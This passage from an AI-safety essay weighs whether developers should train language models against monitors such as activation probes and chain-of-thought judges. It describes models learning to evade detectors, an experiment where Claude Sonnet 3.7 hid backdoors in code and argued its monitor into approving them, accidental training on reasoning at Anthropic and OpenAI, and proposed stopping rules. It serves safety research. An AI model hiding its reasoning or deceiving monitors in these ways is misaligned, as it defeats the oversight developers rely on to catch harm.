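Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about language models but defends a different design, inspired by human compassion. People feel distress when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must somehow read beliefs. In his account, rewards change what people want, while beliefs change when predictions are wrong. The reward therefore doesn't directly push people to believe that the friend is fine. Language models don't separate beliefs from desires like this, and nobody knows whether training could make them do so. A frozen reader gives part of the same protection. With either approach, if the model happens on a deceptive plan that the detector misses,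 the reward will reinforce it, as Byrnes acknowledged in a later correction.

By July 2026, the debate had moved from whether developers may train on any monitor to how many they can safely train on. On this view, training on one detector makes it and similar detectors unreliable but leaves unrelated ones intact. It could be acceptable to train on the chain of thought if probes still worked afterwards, or on probes if the chain of thought stayed informative. The danger is that developers will train on every reliable monitor and have none left for testing.

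### Whether detectors fail together

The July argument depends on monitors failing separately, and extending MacDermott's example shows how much. Suppose training on one detector raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 30%, and the developer then tests the models with a second detector that was not used in training. If the second detector still catches 90% of misaligned models, 79% of the models that pass are aligned. If the training has also taught models to evade the second detector, so that it catches only half of the misaligned ones, 44% of the models that pass are aligned, which is less than the 50% the developer could have had by testing alone. In this example, training on the first detector gives a better result than testing alone only if the second still catches at least 61% of misaligned models.

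The evidence differs by type of monitor. In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, text judges tended to fail together, even when some had no role in training. Probes look better, since several teams could fit a new one after training, but those teams mostly tested the new probes on known kinds of bad output.

Monitors of different kinds can also fail together. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training only on outputs can make a model's written reasoning less revealing, even when the judge never sees that reasoning. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise to safe-looking reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe answer more likely, so training reinforces both. A developer who follows Mowshowitz's rule and trains only on the output [X] can therefore still damage the monitoring technique [T].

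*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors in code. When the only monitor read just the finished code, the model used its reasoning to devise subtler backdoors. When the only monitor also read the reasoning, the model used its reasoning to persuade the monitor that the code was harmless. When both monitors were used in training, the model could no longer use reasoning to succeed more often without alerting one of them. The survey concludes that training on several diverse monitors at once may be safer than training on one. That may be right, but a monitor used in training can no longer serve as an independent test.

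McGrath also concedes that diversity has a limit. The most successful interpretability tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so all of them could miss something that a model represented differently.

### What the lost visibility is worth

Nanda argues that if training on a probe ruins it, this counts against the method only if the method also failed to improve behavior, or if the probe was useful and important. The chain of thought is useful and important because anyone can read it. He thinks hidden states have not yet proved valuable except in probes for misuse.

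This argument also counts against training. If nobody trusts a deception probe enough to test a model with it, a developer has little to lose by breaking it, but also little reason to believe that a better score means a more honest model. A weak probe can still be a useful reward when developers can measure the outcome another way, as they can with the generator of training tasks. Without such a measurement, they can't interpret the result.

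How much visibility a developer loses probably depends on what the rest of the reward encourages. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a framework from Google DeepMind that sorts rewards for the chain of thought by how they relate to rewards for the output. The two conflict if, for example, the model is rewarded for outputs that cheat but penalised for mentioning cheating in its chain of thought. In the experiments, conflicting rewards made the reasoning less informative. If the same holds for hidden states, a probe penalty is most dangerous where the task rewards what the probe penalises. In such cases, correcting the task's reward helps more than improving the probe, as the biography experiments suggested.

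### What developers say they do

Public accounts give only indirect evidence about whether frontier developers train on activations. According to the April 2026 survey, the normal practice is little or no training against probes and other detectors that read short stretches of a model's computation. In February, Nanda said he would be very surprised if frontier developers trained on activations soon, because they would have to change highly optimised software. A commenter thought that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days of work. These are individuals' estimates, not statements of company policy.

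Developers have said more about the chain of thought, which makes it a useful comparison. OpenAI lists safety training, behavioral testing, code review and monitoring of written reasoning among its layers of defence. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to monitor this reasoning an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' joint industry body, takes a similar position in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), but warns that such monitoring misses harms that don't require complex reasoning. It recommends that, all else equal, developers should prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice". According to the April survey, OpenAI and Sam Bowman of Anthropic have both said that the judges used in alignment training don't see the chain of thought.

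Keeping to this has proved difficult. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes three cases from Anthropic's own reports. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid training against the chain of thought. A technical error later exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 to the reward in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Another error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

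Redwood Research suggests that someone could have caught the larger error by reading 100 random inputs to the reward function. If 8% of inputs contained the reasoning, the chance that at least one of the 100 did is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. For the smaller error, that chance is at most 1%. An automated check that changes only the chain of thought and tests whether the reward changes would do better. Redwood adds that Anthropic relied little on written reasoning in its risk assessments at the time, so these errors may not reflect how carefully it protects what it does rely on.

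OpenAI had the same problem. It built a system to detect such training, scanned its past runs, and found that some graders had read recent models' chains of thought.

### Whether anyone would notice

OpenAI investigated whether accidentally grading its models' reasoning during training had made them harder to monitor, and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) mostly agrees. Giving the grader the reasoning had no easily measured effect on its scores, and OpenAI's standard measure of monitorability stayed about the same. This evidence removed about 80% of the Redwood reviewer's added concern.

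A failure within the remaining 20% could go unnoticed. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down each time, only about 15 episodes in a million would be involved. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while its reasoning on every other subject stayed as informative as before. The reviewer estimates about a 3% chance that training suppressed this kind of evidence.

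A probe could lose a rare but important use in the same way, and Wong and colleagues have shown that a probe can lose much of its recall in a run where the policy never cheats. Schoen expects developers to adopt any useful method until someone proves that it causes hiding, and his complaint about this burden of proof is strongest here. Nanda replies that such proof would be easy to produce and that he would probably assign someone to the work. Easy proof is plausible for open models, but outsiders usually can't read a commercial model's hidden states or repeat its training.

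Results from small models also may not carry over to larger ones. The experiments on training with probes mostly used models with between half a billion and 14 billion weights. Goodfire says its hallucination reward held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, but Redwood's reviewer guesses that a frontier run might involve ten trillion tokens, thousands of times as many. Larger models may also find honest solutions more often, which reduces the incentive to cheat. But OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum warn that future models could learn to conceal their reasoning deliberately, and experiments on small models that never try this can't show how well a monitor would detect it.

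### A procedure for deciding

While the disagreement remains unsettled, a developer can still act sensibly by starting with the weakest intervention that might solve the problem and moving to a stronger one only if that fails.

| Intervention, from weakest to strongest | What it puts at risk |
| --- | --- |
| Correct the task or its reward | No monitor |
| Use the readout to flag or rank finished outputs | No monitor, if the results stay out of training |
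| Leave flagged outputs out of training | The policy still learns from whatever the readout misses |
| Reward the policy with a frozen reader's score | The policy may learn to write text that fools this readout and similar ones |
| Reward it with a score from its own states, without gradients | The same, and the states may drift |
| Send gradients through the score | Training directly changes the states that the readout uses |

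Before using any of the last four, the developer should keep some monitors out of training, and these should differ in kind from the first readout. A second probe trained on the same labels could inherit any errors in them. A better set would include a probe trained on labels from another source, a judge that reads the text, and a check against facts outside the model. A small trial run can show whether these monitors lose accuracy when the policy trains on the first readout. The developer should also enforce the separation in software, since written rules did not keep chains of thought away from graders.

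*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* adds the condition that a developer should keep the version of the model from before training on internal signals, run its evaluations on that version and make it as widely available as the new one. Requiring the developer to publish both may be unreasonable if the old version is harmful, but keeping the old version is easy and gives the developer something to compare with and return to. The developer needs to test both versions, because testing only the old one would miss anything the model learned later.

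Developers need to set stopping rules before training starts, because a rising score makes it tempting to continue. One rule could be to stop if a reserved monitor's recall on a fixed set of bad outputs falls from 90% to 70%. The set must be large enough to distinguish such a fall from chance. With 20 outputs, the monitor would catch only four fewer, which could be due to chance. With 100, the standard error at 90% recall is only three percentage points. Developers should also stop if the readout's score improves but an independent measure of behavior does not. When either rule is triggered, they should go back to the earlier version of the model and change the training method, because fitting a new probe and continuing would start to make the next monitor unreliable.

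The number of attempts also needs a limit. If a test passes 10% of misaligned models and the developer's methods never produce an aligned one, ten attempts give a 65% chance that at least one misaligned model will pass.

Finally, people who did not build the readout should audit the model's behavior, including outputs that no monitor flagged. If they check 300 randomly chosen outputs and find nothing wrong, the true rate of bad outputs is probably below 1%. A check of that size would probably catch common faults, but it would almost certainly miss misbehavior that occurs once in 100,000 answers.

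### Hallucination and deception

For hallucination, this procedure can end in training on a probe. A developer would start by monitoring the original model and inserting its corrections, which already helped in Goodfire's test. If that isn't enough, training with a reward from a frozen reader is reasonable, because people can check the claims against outside sources afterwards. They could still do so if the probe broke, though the developer would lose a detector that uses little compute. The final check should use a different judge from the one that labelled the training data, and people should check a sample by hand. The developer should stop training if the probe's score keeps improving but false claims no longer decrease, or if the policy withdraws too many true claims.

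Researchers usually have no known answer to check a suspected deception against. Smith and colleagues explain why strategic deception can't yet be labelled reliably, and without labels nobody can measure whether training reduced it. The task may also reward deception that succeeds, and this kind of conflict between the task and the probe is the most likely to teach a model concealment. The sensible course for now is to correct tasks that reward lying and keep deception probes for monitoring finished models and investigating what the probes flag. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* starts from a more permissive position but reaches a similar view. Its author is willing to try training out careless work and reward hacking, but thinks developers should probably not deploy a model they catch scheming, which means secretly working against them.

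Lies are easier to check when background facts show which answer is true, as in Cundy and Gleave's dataset. A developer could treat lies of that kind much like hallucinations, provided the detector catches nearly all of them. Success would not show that the model had become honest in general. Training against broader deception would be easier to justify if researchers took models they knew to be deceptive, trained them on one detector, and found that a different kind of detector, held out from training, still caught those that kept deceiving.
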